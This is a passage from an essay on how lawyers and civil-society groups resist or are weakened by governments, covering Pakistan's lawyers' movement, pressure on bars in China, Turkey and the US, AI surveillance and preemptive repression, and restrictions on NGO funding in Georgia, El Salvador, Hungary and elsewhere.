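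Lawyers' political aims are usually narrow. Halliday and colleagues argue that lawyers are more likely to unite over fair trials and independent courts than over wages or welfare, where their clients and their own politics divide them. Even on basic rights, lawyers sometimes do nothing or commit violations themselves. German lawyers' associations expelled their Jewish members in 1933. When Singapore's Law Society criticized a press bill in 1986, the government responded with a law that let the society comment on legislation only when asked. Sixteen chosen cases cannot show how often lawyers resist. MERIP's *Struggling for the Rule of Law* (2009) notes that lawyers rarely use disruptive protest.

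### Pakistan, 2007 to 2009

Pakistan's lawyers led a protest movement from 2007 to 2009. Iftikhar Chaudhry, who became chief justice in 2005, had questioned whether Pervez Musharraf could be both president and army chief. On 9 March 2007, Musharraf suspended him for alleged misuse of office (Phelps 2009, *Pakistan's Lawyers Movement (2007-2009)*). Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched. Bar associations invited Chaudhry to speak, and the crowds along the road from Islamabad to Lahore were so large that a drive of about five hours took about a day.

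According to Noria Research's *Rule of Law, Justice and Constitutionalism in Pakistan*, the lawyers mobilized through their bar associations, and students, shopkeepers' unions and political parties soon joined them. In May, about 40 people died in fighting in Karachi when Chaudhry tried to address the bar there. The Supreme Court reinstated him in July.

On 3 November Musharraf declared a state of emergency. Seven Supreme Court judges, including Chaudhry, ordered officials and the army not to enforce it, but the army ignored them. Musharraf removed more than sixty senior judges, and police arrested lawyers across the country.

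Opposition parties won the February 2008 election, and lawyers marched on Islamabad that June. Musharraf resigned in August, facing impeachment, but his successor, Asif Ali Zardari, delayed Chaudhry's return. In March 2009 the lawyers began a second march, now backed by Nawaz Sharif's large party. The government gave in on 16 March, before the marchers reached the capital.

The lawyers kept pressing the issue for two years, but they probably could not have won alone. Sharif's supporters made the second march larger, and the army chief pushed the government to settle. The judges were not always reliable allies. In an interview quoted in *The Lawyers Movement in Pakistan* (2023), Aitzaz Ahsan, who led the Supreme Court Bar Association in 2008, recalled that many judges were ready to take jobs from Musharraf and that the lawyers had to goad them.

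*Empowerment without Accountability* calls the movement an unparalleled example of a profession mobilizing to support judges. The movement's success also made lawyers harder to restrain. In December 2019, hundreds of them stormed a heart hospital in Lahore after a quarrel with doctors, and several patients died.

### How China and Turkey weakened the bar

Chinese lawyers have no independent bar to mobilize through. They must belong to an association that the justice ministry supervises, and local justice bureaus can take away their licenses. On 9 July 2015 police seized Wang Yu, a lawyer known for defending activists, and over the following weeks they detained or questioned roughly 300 lawyers, legal assistants and activists. A court later sentenced the head of her law firm to seven years in prison for subversion. China then had roughly 300,000 lawyers, so the police had targeted at most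 about one in a thousand, but the others could see that no organization would defend them.

Turkey's government divided the country's bars without ending their independence. A law of July 2020 allowed 2,000 lawyers to form a rival bar in any province with more than 5,000 lawyers, which in practice meant Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir. The government said this would make the bars more democratic, while most bar presidents saw it as punishment for their criticism. The law also cut the large bars' share of votes in the national union. Bars had received roughly one delegate for every 300 members, but now received a small fixed number plus one for every 5,000 members. A bar with 45,000 members would get 9 delegates on top of the fixed number, instead of about 150 under the old rule.

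Few lawyers left the original Istanbul Bar, which still has about 70,000 members, but prosecutors soon targeted its leaders. In December 2024 the bar issued a statement about two journalists killed in Syria, whom prosecutors considered members of a terrorist group. The pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, in *Yeni Parti destek veriyordu fark yedi*, reports that prosecutors sought 3 to 12 years in prison for the bar's president, İbrahim Kaboğlu, and ten board members. A separate court ordered the board removed in March 2025, but it stayed in office during its appeal.

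On 9 January 2026 a criminal court acquitted all eleven defendants (Sputnik Türkiye, *İstanbul Barosu davasında Başkan Kaboğlu ve 10 yönetici hakkında karar açıklandı*, 2026). That October, with the removal suit apparently unresolved, Kaboğlu told the bar's general assembly that elected officeholders should leave office only through elections (Son Dakika, *İstanbul Barosu Başkanı İbrahim Kaboğlu*, 2026). The next day he lost the presidency to Ümit Kocasakal, who won 9,970 votes to his 6,860 in the unofficial count. The members could still choose their own leader, although it is unclear how much the prosecution influenced their vote.

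### Executive orders against American law firms

In the United States, state courts and bars license lawyers, so a president cannot disbar his critics. In 2025 President Trump instead pressured large law firms through their clients. In his order of 6 March, *Addressing Risks From Perkins Coie LLP* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the firm of commissioning a false "dossier" against him in 2016, working with activist donors to overturn election laws, and using racial quotas in hiring. The order suspended its employees' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings, and required agencies to end contracts involving the firm where the law allowed. Trump issued similar orders against other firms, some of which had employed lawyers who investigated him.

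Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four federal judges ruled in their favor. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell held that the order punished the firm for its views and violated its clients' right to counsel. Nine other firms, including Paul Weiss, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, avoided such orders or had them withdrawn by promising $940 million in free legal services, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026).

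The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals on 2 March 2026, then changed its mind within a day. It argues that the lower courts intruded on the president's power to address discrimination and security risks (WHIO, *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*). An appeals court heard the case on 14 May. It had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said a divided opinion could send the case to the Supreme Court (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026).

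The settlements show a collective action problem among firms. Perkins Coie's fifteen largest clients supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held federal contracts or subcontracts. A client worried about its contracts could move to a firm that had settled. If every large firm had refused to settle, such clients would have had few other firms to choose from. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but most of the largest did not. Settling also led prominent lawyers to leave several firms.

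### Legal AI and the size of the profession

Lawyers' leverage depends on how much of their work others can do without them. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database before it answers, or without AI. Both tools generally improved the quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most of the six tasks, by about 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. The study tested students rather than practicing lawyers, and the tasks were short, but both tools are now old, so the results may understate what lawyers can do with newer ones.

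A lawyer who works twice as fast can serve twice as many clients, so the profession will shrink only if demand grows more slowly than productivity. Hiring has not collapsed so far. According to the National Association for Law Placement, a record 93.4 percent of American law graduates in the class of 2024 found jobs within about ten months. This is only mildly reassuring, because large firms recruit up to two years ahead. Support staff may be more exposed to job losses than lawyers. In 2025 the London firm Clifford Chance planned to cut about 50 support jobs, partly because of AI. If firms later hire fewer junior lawyers to do research and review documents, bar associations will have fewer new members and less income from dues.

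A smaller bar could still protest, but its boycotts would matter less if courts could work without it. If Pakistan's judges had allowed people to argue their cases with AI in 2007, Musharraf could have kept more of the courts running while the lawyers marched. Most courts would not allow this today, and judges who sympathized with a boycott might refuse to allow it.

Fabricated citations also slow the replacement of lawyers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By 2026 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 decisions worldwide dealing with AI fabrications, many of them in filings by people without a lawyer. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that leading AI tools built for legal research also gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of test questions. In the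 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, however, students using Vincent fabricated about as little material as students working without AI, which suggests that better tools and checking can reduce the problem.

Some regulators have begun to let AI companies compete with traditional firms. Arizona has allowed people who are not lawyers to own law firms since 2021. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Garfield charges as little as £2 for a letter. Its AI is not allowed to propose case law, clients must approve each step, and human solicitors are responsible for its mistakes.

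Ending lawyers' monopoly on legal work could help many people, but a government could also do it to punish a critical bar. It would reduce lawyers' income and make a boycott easier to defeat, and the government could truthfully say it was making legal help cheaper. Turkey's government likewise presented its 2020 law as a democratic reform. Regulators could lower this risk by opening routine work to AI firms while leaving licensing and discipline to a body that ministers do not control.

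### Cheaper claims and ignored rulings

Legal fees keep many people from enforcing their rights. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. Suppose the police wrongly seize a street vendor's $2,000 cart, and a lawyer would need ten hours at $300 an hour to recover it. Even if she were sure to win, suing would leave her $1,000 worse off. If AI let the lawyer work twice as fast and he passed on the saving, the case would cost $1,500 and be worth bringing.

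Small violations would then become more expensive for a government that obeys its courts. A thousand vendors could sue where none had before, and the police might stop seizing carts. The government could use AI to defend itself too, and courts with too few judges could take years to hear the cases. But if courts could hear them without long delays, cheap claims might protect some rights better than an organized bar does, because bars have rarely taken much interest in street vendors.

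Making lawsuits cheap is much less useful against a government that ignores rulings. Pakistan's judges issued their order on the first day of the emergency, and more orders would not have changed what the army did. Restoring the judges took sixteen months of marches and boycotts, an election and a deal among politicians. AI could have drafted the petitions and helped Pakistanis see that Musharraf had broken the law, but it could not have supplied the lawyers who gave up their fees and faced the police, or the parties that joined them. A society that let its bar decline because software had made lawsuits cheap would probably notice little difference until its government stopped obeying the courts.

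## Repression that targets organizations before they act

Preemptive repression, which political scientists also call preventive repression, is action to disable opponents before they mobilize. A government might watch a group's leaders, block its bank account, ban its meetings or arrest the people likely to call a march. When Chinese police cracked down on lawyers in 2015, for example, they targeted a few hundred who took political cases and knew one another, and left the rest of the profession alone. Political scientists contrast this with reactive repression, such as firing on a crowd that has already gathered.

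Most people who complain about a government never do anything more. Punishing them all would take many police officers and create new enemies, and a ruler can learn from their complaints which local officials are failing. An organizer is more dangerous because she can bring other people with her. Suppose a union has 200 branch secretaries who can each persuade 100 members to march. If police arrest half the secretaries the night before, the march may shrink from 20,000 people to 10,000. Police who can issue 200 fines in an afternoon will then fine one marcher in 50 instead of one in 100, so some of the remaining 10,000 may stay home too.

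### What Chinese censors deleted

Chinese social media provides some of the best evidence that a government treats critics and organizers differently. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 websites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The posts dated from the first half of 2011 and covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each.

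Censors deleted about 80 percent of the posts that took a side on three events linked to collective action, including Ai Weiwei's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, whether the posts supported or criticized the government. They deleted about 10 percent of the posts that took a side on three policy topics, including the one-child policy and food prices, again regardless of the view. They left up a post that accused all of a city's officials of keeping mistresses. They deleted another that praised the government's housing demolition policy, because it discussed a bombing by a man who had lost his home.

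Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with opposition. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumor that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province, and censors removed much of the discussion. They also removed local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. King and colleagues think the censors did this because he had a record of organizing people.

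The study could not measure self-censorship or the effect of arresting bloggers, so people may have kept their most dangerous criticism to themselves. Censors also consistently removed pornography and criticism of censorship. The posts date from before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, and the government has tolerated less criticism since then. The results therefore show what Chinese censors cared about most in 2011, but not that people in China can safely criticize their leaders today.

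People did most of this work by hand. A single website could employ up to 1,000 censors, and King and colleagues believed that no automated method of the time could match the censors' accuracy. Users could easily fool keyword filters, for example by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official slogan "harmonious society". Current language models can often work out such meanings from context, so a government could now do the same work with far fewer censors.

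### Guatemala's police archive

Censorship shows what a government fears, but not whether acting early works. The records of Guatemala's National Police are unusually informative about that because the officers who wrote them never expected outsiders to read them. The political scientist Christopher Sullivan and his team went through more than 300,000 documents for *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (2016) and recorded political events by place and month.

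Between 1975 and 1985, open dissent fell after police repressed meetings, training and fundraising, but grew after they repressed protests already underway. A raid on a private meeting has fewer witnesses than an attack on a march, and it can deprive a group of the people and money it needs to respond. In a related article, *Undermining Resistance* (2016), Sullivan found that police looked for preparations like these to anticipate challenges, and used this kind of repression specifically against groups with radical demands.

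Police may have raided groups that were already failing, in which case the raids would look more effective than they were. Sullivan tried to rule this out by isolating changes in repression that dissent had not caused. To do this, he used reports from human rights organizations, which affected how the police behaved. The results held up, but he acknowledges that the reports may also have encouraged protesters, which would weaken the test.

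In February 1976, an earthquake cut roads, telephone lines and electricity across part of Guatemala. Liu and Sullivan, in *And the Heat Goes On*, compared places inside and outside the fault zone. Where the damage was worst, police could no longer watch new groups form, so more groups mobilized and the police responded with more repression. Repression declined again as the state repaired the damage.

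The earthquake may have affected politics in other ways. Survivors set up cooperatives and aid organizations gained new rights, so the police had more groups to confront. Liu and Sullivan adjusted for protests and organizing, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of losing surveillance from the effects of the upheaval around it. If they are right, a fall in police violence may mean that surveillance has improved. It would not show that the police have become more humane, since the same force tortured and killed people on its lists.

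### When organizing and surveillance both get cheaper

Phones and social media help people organize and help governments watch them. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) use game theory to study who gains when technology makes both easier. In their model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organizing.

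When a group organizes more, the government has more reason to put effort into prevention, which gives the group less reason to organize because its work is more likely to be wasted. The government therefore does more prevention when organizing becomes easier. Easier prevention also discourages the group from organizing. Dragu and Lupu conclude that technology increases both the amount of preventive repression and the chance that it succeeds.

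Suppose a group values an organized challenge at 100, organizing takes effort equivalent to 40, and police have a 50 percent chance of stopping the challenge before it happens. The expected benefit is 50, which exceeds the effort, so the group goes ahead. New technology then cuts the effort to 25 but raises the chance of being stopped to 80 percent. The expected benefit falls to 20, so the group gives up even though organizing has become much easier.

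In the model, the government can act first and has failed once the group organizes, so the model has little bearing on established mass movements. A technology that made only organizing easier could help the opposition, but Dragu and Lupu expect authoritarian governments to ban it if they can.

Successful prevention is also hard to see, because there is no protest for police to attack. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), which used rainfall to isolate changes in protest in African provinces and American states, found that dissent did not significantly affect later repression where governments already repressed preventively. Human rights scores that depend on reports of visible abuse, including those Chilton and Versteeg used, could therefore improve in a country where opponents have lost the ability to organize.

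Better surveillance might also lead rulers to end political competition they now allow. Slantchev and Matush argue in *The Authoritarian Wager* (2019) that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while those with moderate capacity may allow open competition. If so, AI could do the most harm in countries where rulers currently tolerate opposition because they cannot suppress it.

Rulers have usually had to leave prevention to security agencies with interests of their own. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models two ways an agency can serve itself. It can use its political influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or it can make money through corruption that does not reduce the ruler's share. In the model, the ruler is more likely to stay in power if the agency can only use political influence. A plausible reason is that an agency that takes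 its share from the ruler needs him to remain in office, whereas an officer who collects bribes from smugglers has less reason to watch dissidents. Automated surveillance could make prevention more reliable because software can't be bribed.

### Why membership lists help the police

Suppose a government searches a population of 10 million for 1,000 organizers. Its software detects 90 percent of organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list contains 900 organizers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than 1 percent of the people on it are organizers.

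Suppose the government applies the same software to an association with 5,000 members, 500 of whom are organizers. The software flags 450 organizers and 45 other members, so 91 percent of the people it flags are organizers.

The software is equally accurate in both cases. The results differ because the base rate, the share of organizers among the people searched, is one in 10,000 in the general population and one in 10 in the association. If officers need ten hours to investigate each person, the national search takes about a million hours. The search of the association takes fewer than 5,000 hours and finds half as many organizers.

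A membership list is therefore valuable to the police even if it contains no secrets. In 2021, Hong Kong's police alleged that the Hong Kong Alliance, which organized the city's annual vigil for victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, was a foreign agent, and demanded information about its members, staff and finances. The group's leaders refused, and three later received prison sentences of four and a half months. The city's highest court overturned their convictions in March 2025, but the Alliance had disbanded years before.

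Unorganized critics may not stay hard to find. If better software reduced false alarms from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the national search would flag about 1,900 people, and 47 percent of them would be organizers. AI could also do much of the follow-up work that now requires officers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million, along with a large network of informants. A government that could replace most of such a workforce with AI would save a lot of money.

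### AI surveillance in China

Economists have found signs that facial recognition reduces protest. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared Chinese government contracts for the technology with data on local unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and weather that would normally bring protesters out later had less effect in places that had bought more. The companies that won the contracts afterwards developed more new software, including for commercial customers.

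The study's use of weather makes it less likely that the result merely reflects calmer places buying more cameras. But governments that bought facial recognition may also have strengthened their police in other ways, and the study cannot show whether the cameras helped police find organizers or just frightened everyone.

Xu Xu's "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021) provides more direct evidence about whom governments target. Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not yet. Surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and higher spending on public security, while local governments provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everyone fairly content when they cannot identify their opponents, and that surveillance lets them arrest those opponents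 instead. This supports the worry that rulers who spend on welfare out of fear, as Oman's may have done, would spend less once surveillance improved.

In Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police files, and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the police app connected to it in 2019. The behavior the app treated as suspicious included rarely using the front door and collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm", the kind of volunteer work that keeps a congregation going.

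A leaked government document reports that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The government said it was preventing terrorism, after attacks that had killed dozens of people. The risk of false alarms restrains a government only if it is unwilling to detain innocent people, and officials in Xinjiang were willing to detain thousands of people in one week on very weak evidence.

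Reports about language models are newer and less complete. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were promoting and debugging a tool to monitor social media for calls to protest in Western countries. The users claimed the tool would send reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025, OpenAI said other users, apparently linked to the Chinese government, had asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for monitoring systems. One proposal was to track Uyghurs' movements. Another user wanted to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion.

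These reports show what officials and contractors want, but not that the systems they propose are working. Each company can also see only what people do with its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. A government that runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in any company's report.

### Surveillance of groups in democracies

Elected governments use similar tools. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI secretly tried to disrupt American organizations including the Communist Party, civil rights groups and the Ku Klux Klan. Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati, in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, argue that new technology is changing repression in all states, including democracies.

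*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, Russia's Sfera, British police vans with live facial recognition, and a license-plate network run by the American company Flock Safety. It found many of the same features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of data collected for other purposes and human oversight that users ignored in practice. Sania, Ziosi and Barez had expected these features to vary widely between the two. Systems divided among many agencies and companies could also be hard to hold to account, because nobody was responsible for the whole.

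The researchers chose systems that already fit a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often police AI leads to abuse. The six systems also do very different things. Amsterdam developed Slimme Check to look for errors and fraud in welfare applications, which has little to do with opposition groups. Police have used Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, to detain known activists on their way to protests.

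The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in November 2025 that more than 50 American agencies had also run hundreds of searches connected to protests on Flock's network. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, but someone who parks near several demonstrations could appear in a police search without ever having joined a group.

On 25 September 2025, President Trump issued a national security memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It cited the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk two weeks earlier and the attempts on Trump's life. It directed federal terrorism task forces to investigate both the attackers and the organizations and funders behind political violence, so that the task forces could "intervene in criminal conspiracies before they result in violent political acts". It also directed the Treasury to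 trace the funding and the Internal Revenue Service to make sure tax-exempt groups were not financing such violence.

Preventing political murder is a legitimate aim, and a conspiracy to kill is a crime before anyone dies. But critics, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center for Justice, fear that the government will use the memorandum against lawful groups. The memorandum lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the common threads in the violence. It does not mention the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, that June. Critics also point out that no federal law lets the president designate a purely domestic group as a terrorist organization, and that an investigation can scare away donors even if it finds no wrongdoing.

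The objection about political views is the strongest because starting from them, like searching the whole country for organizers, produces so many false alarms. Suppose 20 million Americans hold strongly anti-capitalist views and 200 of them are planning violence. An investigator who started from those views would pick the wrong person 99,999 times out of 100,000. Starting from evidence such as threats or weapons purchases would produce far fewer mistakes, so it matters a great deal how officials choose their targets. In December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups whose actions may amount to domestic terrorism. A group that doesn't know it is on such a list cannot challenge its inclusion in court.

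American courts have sometimes protected groups from this kind of scrutiny. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of local members of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a state judge fined it $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that forcing it to hand over the names would violate its members' freedom of association. AI could make this protection less useful, because police who use it to combine location records, license plates and online contacts may be able to work out who belongs to a group without asking for its list.

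### How preemptive repression fails

Preemptive repression can backfire when the target already has organized supporters. Musharraf suspended a judge in 2007 and faced two years of protests by Pakistan's lawyers. The Guatemalan results suggest that early repression works better against groups that are still forming, and probably better still if the public never hears about it. AI might help a government act earlier and more secretly, but a single leak could expose hundreds of secret arrests and cause a scandal.

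Bad data can also mislead a government. Police files contain outdated addresses and mistaken identities, and the most careful organizers leave few digital traces. Each wrongful arrest wastes officers' time and may turn a loyal citizen into an opponent. The government in Xinjiang had enough police and camps to absorb many such errors, but a poorer or less secure government might not.

Officials may also distort the information that reaches a ruler. Sullivan notes that Guatemalan police had reason to exaggerate the threat from a movement to get a larger budget, or to play it down to appear successful. AI trained on such reports would repeat their errors. A central government could avoid some of this distortion by having AI analyze messages and camera footage instead of local summaries. Local officials would still influence the results if they decided where to put the cameras or which arrests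 to record.

Finally, groups adapt to repression. Hong Kong's protesters organized without central leaders in 2019, so police could not end the movement by arresting a few people. A group can also stop keeping a membership list, but then it will have trouble collecting dues, electing leaders or replacing those in prison. The pledges that reassured union members in the example of the banned march would also give the police the names of would-be marchers before anyone left home.

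## Who pays for civil society: funding restrictions and concentrated wealth

If a group stops collecting dues to keep its members' names secret, it has to find money elsewhere, often from foundations or foreign governments. A ruler can then disable the group by cutting off that money, without arresting any organizers. AI could also make ordinary members poorer and a few people much richer, in which case groups might survive only by relying on money from the people they are supposed to keep in check.

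### Disabling a group without banning it

Many restrictions on nongovernmental organizations look like ordinary regulation. A government can require every group to register under vague criteria or to reapply each year. It can forbid "political" work without defining the word. It can require groups to get approval for each foreign grant, tax the grant, or label the recipient a foreign agent, which frightens off partners and volunteers. An audit can occupy a small staff for months, and freezing a group's bank account stops it from paying salaries and rent before any court has ruled.

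Some rules on NGO registration and funding prevent fraud, and most countries have a few. In *The Assault on Civil Society*, Chaudhry (2022) uses the term "administrative crackdown" for laws meant to obstruct NGOs in general. She found that between 1990 and 2013, 38 countries required government approval for foreign funding and 24 prohibited at least some of it. Democracies also passed such laws, though less often. Registration was burdensome in 76 percent of yearly records for autocracies and 30 percent for democracies.

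*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) reports that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign aid to NGOs over two decades. Restrictions were most likely where a country was receiving a lot of aid and had just held a competitive election. A government in that position has seen that it could lose power, and it may suspect that foreign money is helping its opponents.

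A 2009 Ethiopian law required any group that worked on rights to raise 90 percent of its money inside the country, where few people could afford to give and many were afraid to. Groups that dug wells or ran clinics could still take foreign money. Over the next two years, the number of registered local NGOs fell from 2,275 to 1,701, while the number of international ones fell only from 266 to 262.

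*Who survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash) found that many of the groups that disappeared were "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly to collect grants. Losing those harmed no one's rights. But many human rights groups also closed, and others survived by switching to development work. The law therefore removed some fraud along with much of the country's independent monitoring.

In 2019, Ethiopia replaced the law that had restricted foreign funding. ICNL's *Seven Years On* concludes that the new law significantly expanded civic space, people's legal and practical ability to associate, assemble, speak and raise money. The new law restored access to foreign funding, and groups resumed work they had given up. But the government kept the power to stop them, and its regulator suspended several prominent rights groups in late 2024.

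### When governments choose paperwork over violence

Chaudhry argues that governments use violence against NGOs mainly when they face an immediate threat, such as a wave of protests, because a new law takes too long. Governments use administrative restrictions against slower threats, such as groups that monitor elections or train voters. These restrictions draw less condemnation abroad, and citizens may take them for routine regulation. Violence can also fail if the people ordered to carry it out refuse.

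Her data mostly support this. As legislative elections became more competitive, governments were more likely to restrict foreign funding and political activity by NGOs. More protests were accompanied by more violence against activists, but not by more of these legal restrictions. Her measure of violence relies on allegations recorded by Amnesty International, so it probably misses attacks that nobody reported. These are statistical associations, and a government can use violence and legal restrictions at the same time.

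Freezing an account takes far fewer people than dispersing a crowd. A prosecutor signs an order and a bank employee enters it, and neither has to face the people it harms. Funding restrictions therefore already avoid most of the risk that the people carrying them out will refuse, and AI that monitored transactions could reduce the number of people needed even further.

Foreign donors have had some leverage over governments considering restrictions on foreign funding. In Chaudhry's data, countries that depended more on Western aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding, though they were no less likely to ban political work. Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a foreign-agent bill in 2016 after legislators pointed out that foreign organizations paid for health care and schools. "We need this money," one said. The country adopted a similar law in 2024.

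Donors often adapt to legal restrictions instead of resisting them. *Are Donors Really Responding?*, a study by Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss of 148 countries from 1981 to 2013, found that new legal barriers, especially to advocacy, reduced the total aid a country received. Within those countries, donors also moved money from politically sensitive causes to less sensitive ones. A government can change what foreign donors support without banning their grants.

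### Georgia, El Salvador and Hungary

Georgia has tightened its rules on foreign funding every year since 2024. A 2024 law required NGOs and media outlets that received more than 20 percent of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power. A 2025 law set prison terms of up to five years for foreign agents who failed to comply. Parliament also required foreign donors to get government approval for grants. On 4 March 2026 it adopted a further package that took effect the same day, according to ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026). Taking unapproved foreign money can now bring six years in prison.

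Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) describes these laws and related criminal investigations as decimating independent civil society. Its research included interviews with 15 activists, lawyers and NGO leaders, according to a summary in the Georgian newspaper The Messenger (2026). Officials refused a British-funded project to monitor elections and froze the accounts of 12 groups in 2025. One of the 12 had raised enough to operate through the end of 2026 but could not use the money.

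Georgia's government says it is protecting the country from foreign interference. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of parliament, compares the 2024 law to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). In remarks published by the news site Apsny.ge (2026), he blamed three NGOs with money from Brussels for stopping a large hydroelectric dam, and said the country might have to pay the developer $400 million. He also argued that voters had endorsed the law by reelecting his party in 2024.

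These reasons have some basis. Chaudhry notes that American democracy aid to Serbia reached $50 million in 2000, much of it for a student group that led the campaign against the government. The next year, US Secretary of State Colin Powell called American NGOs "such an important part of our combat team". Voters may also reasonably want to know who pays for a campaign against a dam.

Georgia's rules go much further than a public register of donors. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) generally applies to people who act under a foreign principal's direction or at its request, while Georgia's 2024 law applied to any group above the funding threshold. A government that approves each grant can also choose who monitors its elections. In October 2026 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said the newest amendments had increased government control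 and urged Georgia to reconsider the criminal penalties, according to Apsny.ge's report. Georgian officials had declined to meet the commission's delegation.

Georgia began offering NGOs state grants in February 2025. In September 2026, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that the agency responsible would close by the end of the year. Sputnik Georgia (2026), a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying that NGOs did not exist a century ago and were invented as a tool of foreign intervention. Some NGOs are older than that, including the Red Cross, which was founded in 1863. Groups that accepted state grants in place of foreign ones will now lose that funding too.

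El Salvador's Foreign Agents Law of 2025 taxes contributions from abroad at 30 percent, so a $100,000 grant becomes $70,000. A group that had planned to spend $75,000 of that grant on salaries can no longer cover them, even if it spends nothing on rent. President Nayib Bukele accused NGOs and journalists of misusing American aid in a money-laundering scheme. By September 2025, two organizations that had each worked for more than thirty years had announced their closure, citing the financial burden and legal uncertainty.

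In Hungary, voters reversed a measure of this kind. Viktor Orbán's government said the Sovereignty Protection Office, which it opened in February 2024, was meant to protect the country from foreign political interference. The office could investigate groups and publish accusations but could not fine them. Its targets were independent journalists, academics and civil society groups with foreign funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026).

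The Tisza party promised to close the office and won the 2026 election. On 30 June, parliament voted to abolish the office by 135 to 44, with six abstentions (Xinhua, *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office*, 2026). The office's head, Tamás Lánczi, said the decision weakened Hungary's democratic self-defense, according to The Insider. Critics of the Hungarian government had kept enough money and freedom to compete until an election, but groups in Georgia may not keep enough to do the same.

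### The aid cuts of 2025

While some governments were blocking foreign funding, others were cutting it. President Trump froze US foreign aid in January 2025. His administration said that much of the spending did not serve American interests, canceled most programs of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and ended the agency's aid work on 1 July. *Diversifying funding was supposed to protect civil society* (Sih, Abruzzini and Wieczorek, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 main donor countries reduced their official aid in 2025, and that total official aid fell by more than 23 percent, the largest annual drop on record.

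A group of organizations that Sih and colleagues work with surveyed its own networks in August and September 2026 and received 195 replies from more than 68 countries. Three-quarters of respondents said their funding was lower than at any time in the past decade. About 40 percent said they had become less vocal or reached fewer people, and a third said they had less control over their priorities. Groups in trouble had more reason to answer, and the organizers want donors to give more, so the percentages may overstate the damage to other groups.

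Midsized local groups suffered most even though they had the most varied sources of income. Having more donors protects a group only if the donors have different reasons to leave. Suppose a group has five donors, each with a one in 10 chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all five that year is one in 100,000. If they all follow the same political trend, the chance could be close to one in 10.

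The cuts also reduced donors' leverage. A government that received large sums through USAID risked losing them if it passed a foreign-agent law. Uganda is now considering a bill that would make anyone who receives money from abroad, even from Ugandan relatives, register as a foreign agent and seek a minister's approval. Botswana's government cut its own funding for the country's NGOs as American money disappeared.

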